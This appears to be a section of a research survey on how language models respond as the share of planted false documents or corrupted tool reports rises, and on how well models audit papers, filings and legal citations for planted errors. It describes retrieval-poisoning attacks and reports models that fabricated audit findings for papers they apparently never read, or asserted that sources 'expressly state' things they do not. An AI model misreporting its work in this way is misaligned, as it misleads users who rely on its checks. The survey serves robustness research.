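The study covers one small model, and nobody checked the automatic scoring against human judgment. The 4-bit compression probably had little effect. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) measured average scores of 69.15% for this format and 69.47% for the uncompressed model on five standard tests, although none of them involved false documents. The choice of model probably matters more, since Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers more readily than GPT-4o in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*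 (2026).

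## GPT-4o, Llama and fact-checking systems as the false share rises

No published study appears to have raised the share of false documents from 0% to 100% and counted how often current models explicitly flag the errors. The experiments that vary the share mostly measure the drop in correct answers instead.

Kurfali and Östling (2025) studied a closely related question in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*. They placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and varied the statements' position, repetition and layout. The models almost always chose one statement without expressing any uncertainty.

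*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) varies the number of planted passages, but its detectors are statistical programs that inspect the passages before the model answers. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, two of these programs each caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer, at a false alarm rate of 1%. With more planted passages, they caught far fewer. In one comparison, a detector went from catching 78 of 80 cases to none of 100. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out from its neighbors, while a large group looks like an ordinary set of relevant results.

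### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with zero to three false passages

Sevgi Yigit-Sert of Ankara University tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, presented in April 2026. The 100 test questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false.

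The true passages came from Wikipedia. The search query included the right answer so that the passages would be likely to contain it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false passages and was instructed to contradict the right answer subtly, in a confident, encyclopedic tone. Because Llama wrote whole passages instead of editing existing ones, the actual false share should match the requested share. In Fasolino's experiment, the two often differed.

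Yigit-Sert prompted the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, and to answer in one sentence if possible. A one-sentence answer leaves little room for flagging an error, and Yigit-Sert did not count flags. The main measure is the override rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without passages but got wrong with them. Yigit-Sert judged the answers by hand.

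| False passages | GPT-4o: override rate | GPT-4o: answers lost, of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B: override rate | Llama 3.1 8B: answers lost, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 28 | 0.417 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 31 | 0.479 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 34 | 0.583 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 42 | 0.563 | 27 |

The numbers of lost answers are calculated from the published rates. Yigit-Sert reports that Llama answered 49 questions correctly without passages, but all four of its rates correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 48, and none do out of 49.

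GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers when every passage was true and 42 when all three were false. Two thirds of the losses in the last row therefore do not depend on the false passages, and the figure of 56.8% greatly overstates the harm those passages did.

Yigit-Sert suggests that the true passages were noisy or incomplete, since software chose them and cut each to its first three or four sentences. The paper reports no check that they contained the answer. An encyclopedia paragraph about a subject may also not mention a popular misconception about it.

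A baseline like the one used for Fasolino's fooled rate avoids this problem. GPT-4o kept 46 known answers when given true passages, and lost at least 14 of them (30%) when all three passages were false. Llama lost at least seven of its 28 (25%).

The evidence is thin for Yigit-Sert's claims that GPT-4o resists false passages better than Llama and that Llama's results break sharply at two false passages. With two false passages, Llama lost 58% of its known answers and GPT-4o lost 46%, a gap within sampling error for groups this small. With three, the two models were level. Llama's slight improvement from two to three false passages amounts to one question.

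Cochran's Q, a statistical test that compares results on the same questions under several conditions, gave p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and p = 0.003 for Llama, so the number of false passages almost certainly affected accuracy. The test can show that accuracy differed somewhere among the four conditions, but not whether it declined gradually or suddenly.

Some of the published answers resemble those in ClashEval, where models accepted small errors more often than large ones. Without passages, a model answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. With two or three false passages, it answered 97 billion, about 13% too high. Other changes were more obvious. With three false passages, a model answered that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight because of its "versatility, adaptability, and ability to deliver precise strikes".

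### Whether wrong answers became more confident

Yigit-Sert also measured how sure the wrong answers sounded. Each answer scored 0 for uncertain or hedged wording, 1 for a neutral tone and 2 for an assertive one. "Confidence inflation" is the average score of wrong answers given with false passages minus that of wrong answers given with true ones. It was higher with three false passages than with one, rising from 1.165 to 1.607 for GPT-4o and from 0.873 to 1.591 for Llama.

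These differences are very large for a scale of 0 to 2. GPT-4o's inflation could reach 1.607 only if its wrong answers with true passages averaged below 0.4, which means at least 60% of them were hedged. The same calculation gives at least 59% for Llama. This suggests that many of the answers lost with true passages were replies such as "the passages do not specify", which would also explain the high starting point.

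If so, the measure compares two kinds of failure. The models often hedged when true passages lacked the answer, while false passages gave them a definite answer to repeat. Setiawan found the same contrast in Llama's abstentions. The wrong answers in each condition also come from different questions, so the measure does not show that false passages make a model state the same mistake more boldly.

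The scoring is also subjective, and Yigit-Sert describes no second rater and no attempt to hide which passages an answer came from. Two of the four published averages, both for one false passage, are impossible if each lost answer counted in the table was scored 0, 1 or 2, so the averages may cover a different set of answers. ClashEval measured the probability a model assigns to its answer, which is only loosely related to how assertive the answer sounds.

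### What 40% and 70% mean in a fact-checking test

Shah reported a much steeper fall for Llama 3.1 8B in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026). Shah asked Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B to label 190 claims in each of four languages as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. With each claim, the models received the article that professional fact-checkers had written about it, after GPT-4o mini had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict.

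For the "misleading edit" condition, Shah altered details in the sentences closest in meaning to the claim, at settings of 40% and 70%. These percentages refer to sentences, not documents. Every article at either setting contains planted errors, so by the definition used for the other experiments the false share is 100% in both cases. Llama's results were:

| Evidence | English accuracy | English claims, of 190 | German accuracy | German claims, of 190 |
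|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.00% | 152 | 70.53% | 134 |
| Misleading edit, 40% | 22.11% | 42 | 30.53% | 58 |
| Misleading edit, 70% | 16.84% | 32 | 24.21% | 46 |

The published accuracy figures seem to be the share of all 190 claims that Llama labeled "refuted", including claims for which that label was wrong. Shah describes scoring only the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, and counting a verdict as right only if the model chose "refuted". But the fact-checkers refuted only 109 of the German claims, and Llama's German score corresponds to 134, so at least 25 of those labels seem to have been wrong. This matters less in English, where the fact-checkers refuted 181 of the claims.

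In the English results, Llama stopped calling 110 claims refuted after the lighter edits. It may have called them "supported" instead, which would mean it adopted the planted errors, or "conflicting evidence", which would come close to flagging them. Shah does not report how the other verdicts divided, but a count of the "conflicting evidence" verdicts would have given a rough detection rate.

Shah also tested deleting the sentences closest to the claim instead of altering them. With deletion at the 40% setting, Llama still labeled 106 English claims as refuted. Deletion reduced the number of refuted verdicts by 46, while alteration reduced it by 110. More than half of the drop from alteration therefore came from the false information, and the rest could have come from the loss of true information.

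It is debatable whether all of this damage counts as error. The claims come from a dataset published in July 2025, after both models were trained, and the models were instructed to base their reasoning on the evidence. If an edited article supports a claim, "supported" is an accurate reading of it. Llama would have needed outside knowledge, or some inconsistency left by the edits, to reach the true verdict.

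The same issue affects Shah's ratings of the models' explanations. DeepSeek R1 scored Llama's English explanations at 19 out of 25 with unaltered evidence and 15.5 at the 70% setting. Shah takes this smaller fall as a sign that automatic ratings underestimate the damage. However, three of the five criteria concern political, cultural and linguistic bias, which altered facts don't necessarily affect. The other two concern logic and the use of evidence, and a careful explanation of a false article can score well on both.

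Language mattered about as much as the edits. With unaltered evidence, Llama labeled only 17.89% of the Romanian claims as refuted, nearly as low as its English score after the heaviest edits. Machine-translating the claims into English raised this to 50.53%. Because Llama's Romanian score was already below 18% before any edits, it can't show the larger losses, in percentage points, that Shah describes for languages with less training data.

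### Health questions with helpful and harmful documents

Amirshahi's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (2026), examines whether models reason about evidence or mainly follow its conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for what appears to be the thesis's health study.

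The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already graded web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added false documents that language models had written by several methods, then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus.

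This table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the consensus on the general health questions, when the user asked neutrally and the prompt contained at most one document:

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Helpful page with facts inverted | False page written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 37.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 34.5 | 4.4 |
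| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 27.9 | 0.4 |

GPT-5 did only slightly better than an open model with 8 billion parameters. The type of document mattered far more than the model. A language model wrote some pages from scratch, given the question and the wrong conclusion, and could argue for that conclusion freely. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this made the pages more fluent and persuasive than rewritten ones. Ordinary harmful pages may also devote less of their text to the exact question.

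The models resisted errors about COVID-19 much better than errors about other topics. When the documents inverted the facts, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on 78.8% of COVID-19 questions and 34.5% of the others. Without documents, it had scored about the same on both sets (86.3% and 88.9%), so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that developers trained models more heavily against COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4.1 may also have been more confident of its COVID-19 answers, which would fit ClashEval's finding that confident models adopt fewer errors.

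Several of the tests with GPT-4.1 can be combined into a rough sweep. These figures all come from the general health questions, with false documents written from scratch:

| Documents in the prompt | False share | Agreed with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| One helpful document | 0% | 97.4% |
| Ten passages, two of them false | 20% | 100% |
| One helpful document and one false one | 50% | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order |
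| Ten passages, eight of them false | 80% | 4.35% |
| One false document | 100% | 1.7% |

Accuracy is nearly perfect when 20% of the documents are false and nearly zero when 80% are. These results come from questions that already favored the correct answer. For example, a user asking about a treatment that does not work said they had heard it works but did not believe it. When the question instead favored the false claim by attributing it to the user's doctor, GPT-4.1 answered none of the questions correctly at 80% false.

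The comparison is rough because the number of documents also changes from row to row. The percentages for the ten-passage tests are consistent with a set of 23 questions, so 4.35% would be one right answer. The larger group of passages also always came first. Order probably explains little of the result, since GPT-4.1 did slightly better in the two-document test when the true document came second. But the order of conflicting documents did affect the verdicts in the thesis's other study, in which five models judged scientific claims and news rumors.

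In the two-document test, a helpful document raised accuracy from 1.7% to about 40%, which supports Amirshahi's conclusion that even one helpful document in an otherwise false set makes models substantially more robust. But with two helpful passages and eight false ones, GPT-4.1 did hardly better than with a false document alone.

The share of false documents can also be high without an experimenter setting it. In one collection, language models had written 77% of the documents to mislead. When ranking software picked the ten most relevant passages, about 94% of them came from these documents, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions was 13.0%.

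### Corrupted detection tools

The models in the health tests could have answered most questions from stored knowledge. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which the model can learn the answer only from the reports it is given. Four detection programs each classify a record of network traffic as harmless or as a particular kind of attack, and report how confident they are. A language model reads the four reports and gives a verdict or abstains.

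Zhang corrupted up to three of the four programs, so the false share goes from 0% to 75% and never reaches 100%. All the corrupted programs gave the same wrong answer, with confidence levels typical of their correct ones. The results with a plain prompt, in percent, were:

| Corrupted programs | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: adopted the error | Qwen2.5 7B: neither | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: adopted the error | Llama 3.1 8B: neither |
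|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 97 | – | 3 |
| 1 | 72 | 2 | 26 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 29 | 19 | 52 | 16 | 7 | 77 |
| 3 | 7 | 49 | 44 | 0 | 39 | 61 |

Most "Neither" responses are abstentions. With one or two corrupted programs, the models rarely adopted the error, and their accuracy fell mostly because they declined to answer. They commonly adopted it only when three of the four programs gave the same wrong answer, and even then Llama abstained more often than it adopted the error.

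The models abstained most often when the programs split two against two, which is also when the most pairs disagree (four, compared with three when one or three programs are corrupted). Their written explanations also suggest that they detected the conflicts and resolved them largely by counting programs. On corrupted reports, 94% of the explanations for abstaining mentioned a conflict between the programs, and 95% of the explanations for adopting an error mentioned how many programs agreed.

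But a model could notice a conflict without recognizing a corrupted program. On 300 records where the uncorrupted programs disagreed by themselves, Llama abstained 63% of the time. A simple vote that gave more weight to the more accurate programs got at least 99% of these records right. Prompting Llama to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on them from 37% to 23%.

When Zhang raised a single corrupted program's reported confidence from 0.5 to 0.99, Qwen's abstentions rose from 1% to 13%, but no model adopted the program's error more often. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters abstained more at every confidence level.

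To counter this, Zhang added evidence that the corrupted programs could not change. Software compared the raw traffic data with known examples of each type of attack, and the language model received the result whenever the programs conflicted. With three programs corrupted, Qwen's accuracy rose from at most 8% to 87–88%, and Llama's from zero to 84%. The comparison takes the place of stored knowledge here and has the same weakness. When Zhang put errors into the known examples, the models often repeated them, even when all four programs were right.

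### Steady declines, thresholds and plateaus

Accuracy changes in quite different ways across these experiments as the false share rises. The next table shows the percentage of right answers at each false share. For Yigit-Sert's experiment, it covers only questions the model could answer without passages.

| Model and experiment | 0% | 20–33% | 50% | 67–80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Yigit-Sert | 62 | 58 | – | 54 | 43 |
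| Llama 3.1 8B, Yigit-Sert | 58 | 52 | – | 42 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Amirshahi and colleagues | 97 | 100 | 39–45 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Zhang | 100 | 72 | 29 | 7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang | 97 | 50 | 16 | 0 | – |

GPT-4.1 showed the clearest threshold, on the health questions. It ignored the false documents completely when they were a minority and followed them almost completely when they were a majority, as a model would if it gave whichever answer more documents supported.

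In Yigit-Sert's test, GPT-4o lost only three more answers when a second of the three passages became false, and eight more when the third did. It was not simply siding with the majority, since a model that always did so would lose no answers to one false passage and all of them to two. Losing the last true passage may have mattered most, but with only 14 extra losses in all, an even decline is hard to rule out.

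A smooth average can also hide sharp changes on individual questions. Suppose a model switches from right to wrong on a third of the questions after one false passage, on another third after two, and on the rest after three. Its average accuracy falls in a straight line, even though its answer to each question changes abruptly. The published averages can't distinguish this model from one that gradually becomes less reliable on every question. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask each question many times at every false share and publish the results for each question.

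These averages often decline steadily as more documents are false. The fooled rate in Fasolino's study also rose with each additional altered passage, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B performed worse as the number of misleading documents grew from one to three.

Llama's results appear to level off after two false passages in Yigit-Sert's test, and its English results appear to level off after the 40% setting in Shah's test, but neither plateau is well established. The evidence for the first is a difference of one question. In Shah's test, the edits affected the most relevant sentences, so the ones added at 70% probably mattered less to the verdict. Shah's test also has no measurement between 0% and 40%, where most of the fall took place.

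A model's score can stay flat as the false share rises simply because the retrieved documents make no difference. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP*, the score on one task stayed between 97.4% and 97.8% whether 20%, 80% or 100% of the retrieved examples had wrong labels. Without any retrieved examples it was 97.6%. On another task, where correct examples helped, the score fell from 94.8% to 85.3% and then to 76.6% at the same three shares. The last score is slightly below the 78.6% the model got without retrieved examples.

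How far accuracy falls depends partly on whether the model can draw on anything besides the documents. In Zhang's test it could not, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero before all the programs were corrupted. GPT-4o knew the answers in Yigit-Sert's test and still gave 43% of them correctly when every passage was false. But stored knowledge does not always prevent a drop to near zero. GPT-4.1 could answer 89% of the general health questions correctly without documents, but only 4% when given a single persuasive false page.

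The rate at which models explicitly flag errors would probably follow yet another pattern as the false share rises. If it resembled the abstentions in Zhang's test, it would peak when about half the documents were false. But GPT-4o mini's detection rate of 77% on RGB suggests that it need not fall to zero when every document is false.

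## Models asked to audit documents for planted errors

Answering a question from retrieved documents rarely requires a model to point out their errors, and some prompts don't allow it. In an audit, the model's only task is to find errors, so detection rates should be highest there. They still range from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the kind of error and the instructions.

### Gemini 3.0 Pro and the invented errors

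The lowest figure comes from *When Auditors Fabricate*, a September 2026 test of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on academic papers about supply chains and medicine. The researchers planted three errors in each paper: a misspelling such as "efficency", a reversed meaning such as "deteriorations" for "improvements", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". They scored 180 errors in 60 papers.

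| Papers | How Gemini received them | Errors found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19 to 81 |
| 10 | A batch of seven and a batch of three | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42 to 75 |
| 48 | Six batches of eight | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1 to 7 |

In the largest test, Gemini failed to process the papers but never reported this. It returned complete tables of findings, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers.

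Batch size probably does not explain the drop in detection, although the researchers recommend small batches. Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors (71%) in the batch of seven papers, and one more paper per batch is unlikely to cut detection to 3%. A long conversation covering all six batches might have overloaded the model, but the study does not report whether the batches shared a conversation.

A failure to fetch the papers, rather than poor judgment, could explain the collapse. The researchers gave Gemini the papers' web addresses and asked it to retrieve them. If it couldn't, it had no text to check but could still guess what kind of phrase the researchers wanted. The single-paper results also fit this explanation. Gemini found all three errors in the medical paper but none in the supply chain paper, where it instead listed six errors that nobody had planted.

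In one case Gemini reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", so it may have had part of that paper's text. The researchers acknowledge they cannot distinguish overload from failed retrieval. They propose repeating the test with a fixed batch size and the text pasted into the prompt.

The 2.8% is therefore weak evidence about Gemini's ability to recognize errors, and better evidence that a model can write a convincing audit of papers it may never have read. Software can catch invented phrases by searching each paper for the phrases the model reports, and would have caught all of them here.

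In the two smaller tests, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 misspellings. These samples are too small to show that absurd errors are easier to find. Also, 8 of the 12 absurd phrases were "dolphin choir", so finding it once may have helped Gemini find it again.

### Twelve AI peer reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test in which the models received each paper directly. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three altered ones. An altered copy usually contained four errors: a false claim about a cited paper, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general fault, such as a contradiction between two sections.

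The errors were subtle, clear, or blatant. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one changed −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one listed 40% and 75% as shares of the same whole.

The team tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two prompts. The short one asked for a referee report in a single sentence, and the long one gave almost 6,000 words of instructions for checking a paper. They also gave both prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run code and download papers. The other systems were three existing AI reviewers and the team's own Skepthical, which combines several models, downloads cited papers and checks calculations with software. These are the percentages of errors found:

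| System and prompt | Astrophysics: citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All astrophysics | All machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
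| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code, short | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Code, long | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 | – |

The other two reviewers, small open models trained on review data, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

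The short prompt does not mention errors, so Gemini's detection rate of 11% to 12% partly reflects what it included in a referee report. A 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error, with brief examples, raised its detection of mathematical errors in the machine learning papers from 11.1% to 80.0%. Gemini could evidently find most of these errors, but when asked for a general review it either did not check for them or did not report them.

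False claims about cited papers were the hardest to detect, because the evidence is in another document. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical was required to download them, and it found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 57.8% with the long prompt and no downloads. More of the errors in that field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, were recognizable to anyone who knew it. The models also seemed to know the machine learning literature better.

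Running code helped with errors that code can check. With the long prompt, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested OpenAIReview, a reviewer that keeps a running summary as it reads. OpenAIReview found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did, but hardly more of the altered mathematical symbols (47.3% against 45.8%), because a summary of earlier pages is little help with a mistake that is visible within one equation.

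Skepthical's lead in astrophysics depends on what it is compared with. With the 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, rates not significantly different from Skepthical's.

### From subtle to blatant errors

Detection usually rose with the severity of the error. The following percentages are averages over the systems, leaving out the two small open reviewers:

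| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Numbers | 53.6 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.3 | 40.4 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| General | 53.5 | 41.0 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 80.7 |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, much as large errors were easier to reject in ClashEval. Among general faults, the middle grade was harder to find than the subtle one because the subtle faults were typos and similar slips, which are easier to spot than a reference to evidence that does not exist. The systems still missed about three quarters of the astrophysics citation errors that reversed the cited paper's conclusion or attributed the wrong topic to it.

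A blatant error did not noticeably reduce detection of the other errors in the same copy. The systems detected 47% of errors when the most obvious of the other errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Nearly every altered copy had four errors, so the benchmark cannot show whether detection changes as the number of errors grows.

Three language models judged whether each review had found each error. For one paper, a member of the team judged the same cases without seeing the models' judgments and agreed with them in 127 of 132. In the other five, the models credited a detection that the human rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

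### FLAWS and the number of guesses

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 713 altered copies of machine learning papers, each with one planted error that undermined a central claim. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors. Each tested model could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and succeeded if any of them contained the error.

| Model | Passages returned, on average | Found with first passage (%) | Found within three (%) | Found within ten (%) |
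|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 19 points when up to ten passages from each model were counted, but by only 3.5 points when up to three were. Much of its lead came from offering more than twice as many passages. Most of the passages GPT-5 offered did not contain the planted error, and nobody checked whether they contained real faults in the papers, so the benchmark does not measure a false alarm rate.

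The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy or could find it again in a fresh session. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed this filter. The peer-review benchmark had no such filter, so the difference between GPT-5's 39.1% and GPT-5.5's 61% to 81% does not measure how much models improved in a year.

### Altered figures from company accounts

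The clearest comparison of models on the same prompt comes from Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*. They had GPT-4o mini extract figures from company filings, then used software to alter 346 of them. The software shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Other models then looked for suspicious figures without access to the filings. GPT-4o's result comes from a separate experiment on the same errors. The detection rates, in percent, were:

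| Model | All errors | 95% interval | Dollar amounts | Other large numbers | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4 | 46.2 to 56.6 | 49.3 | 37.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 67.1 to 76.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5 | 67.6 to 77.2 | 69.6 | 55.6 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.7 | 71.1 to 80.3 | 71.1 | 85.2 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.0 | 83.2 to 90.5 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 98.0 |

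Qwen did clearly best and Llama clearly worst, while the three models between them were statistically indistinguishable. Singh and Pawar argue that no model can reach 100% without the filings, because a wrong dollar amount is often plausible. One of their examples changes Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, an error that a reader could hardly spot without looking up the real figure.

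That makes an 87.0% detection rate surprising. Qwen may have remembered some of the filings, which are public, or noticed that an altered figure did not fit the others. It may also have flagged a large share of the figures. Singh and Pawar do not report how many correct figures each model flagged, and a model that flagged every figure would have scored 100%. Their false positive rate of 0.4% is for a program that compares figures with reference data. The table therefore ranks the models by how many errors they caught, which may differ from how well they tell wrong figures from right ones.

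Singh and Pawar also had other models turn the figures into an analysis, a narrative and a reviewed report. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% on the extracted figures to 50.9% on the final report. They attribute the drop to the rewriting, which buries checkable numbers in prose. But some of the errors had probably disappeared from the text, since only 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report in a related run where Gemini 2.5 Flash did the writing.

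### Reasoning, size and willingness to flag

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured detections and false alarms for 14 model configurations. The models read a passage from an American court opinion or legal brief together with the source it cited, and judged whether the source supported the claim. Verma had replaced some citations with a different case and changed only the page number in others. In court opinions, the models caught 95% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of those to the wrong page of the right case.

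The next table gives percentages for the wrong-page errors in court opinions. The strict prompt told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific claim.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: errors caught | Ordinary prompt: valid citations flagged | Strict prompt: errors caught | Strict prompt: valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5 | 43.7 | 82.6 | 64.2 |
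| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, four configurations caught about 60% of the errors, but their false alarm rates ranged from 12% to 44%. GPT-4o had the highest detection rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest. But if one citation in ten had the wrong page, about 16% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct, compared with 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

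The strict prompt led every model to catch more of the errors but also to flag more of the valid citations. Verma concludes that it made the models more skeptical without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false alarm rate tripled. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since its detection rate rose by 15 percentage points and its false alarm rate by only one.

Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 more willing to flag citations and better at telling errors from valid citations. With the ordinary prompt, reasoning increased the share of errors it caught by 11 percentage points, while it flagged slightly fewer valid citations. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar benefit on 56 English financial documents containing 198 errors. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the F1 score from 23.60% to 44.52% for Qwen3 14B and from 17.58%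 to 38.64% for Qwen3 8B. Recall was still generally below 50%.

In the test by Gokul and colleagues, a step-by-step prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's recall in detecting contradictions by more than half. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 have built-in reasoning modes, which may explain why their results differed from Llama's.

The effect of size is harder to isolate. In Singh and Pawar's test, Qwen3.5 397B was several times larger than Llama 3 70B but also much newer. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer errors than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 but also raised fewer false alarms.

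Models can also invent reasons for accepting an error. In about two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page number, it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who trusted that explanation would be worse off than with no audit.

### What counts as a false alarm

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of clearly wrong flags among all the flags a system raises on the unaltered papers. Verma's rate is the share of valid citations that a model flags, so the two rates are not comparable.

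Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and 2.8% were clearly wrong. The share of clearly wrong flags in astrophysics stayed below 9% for every system in the main test except the small open reviewers. On machine learning papers, it was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three models with the long prompt. The 471-word prompt that helped Gemini find mathematical errors also raised its share of clearly wrong flags on machine learning papers from 3.5% to 21.4%.

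Mathematical flags were the least reliable. For the frontier systems, 30% of mathematical flags were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags for general faults in astrophysics. These rates are less certain than the detection rates, because the models that judged the general flags often disagreed and no human checked their decisions.

Published papers already contain errors, so a model may be right when it flags something that wasn't planted. *When Auditors Fabricate* cites a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which experts planted inconsistencies in long technical documents. The best model found 64% of them, and reviewers judged that most of the unplanted problems the models reported were genuine. Counting every report of an unplanted problem as a false alarm would have made the models look much worse than they were.

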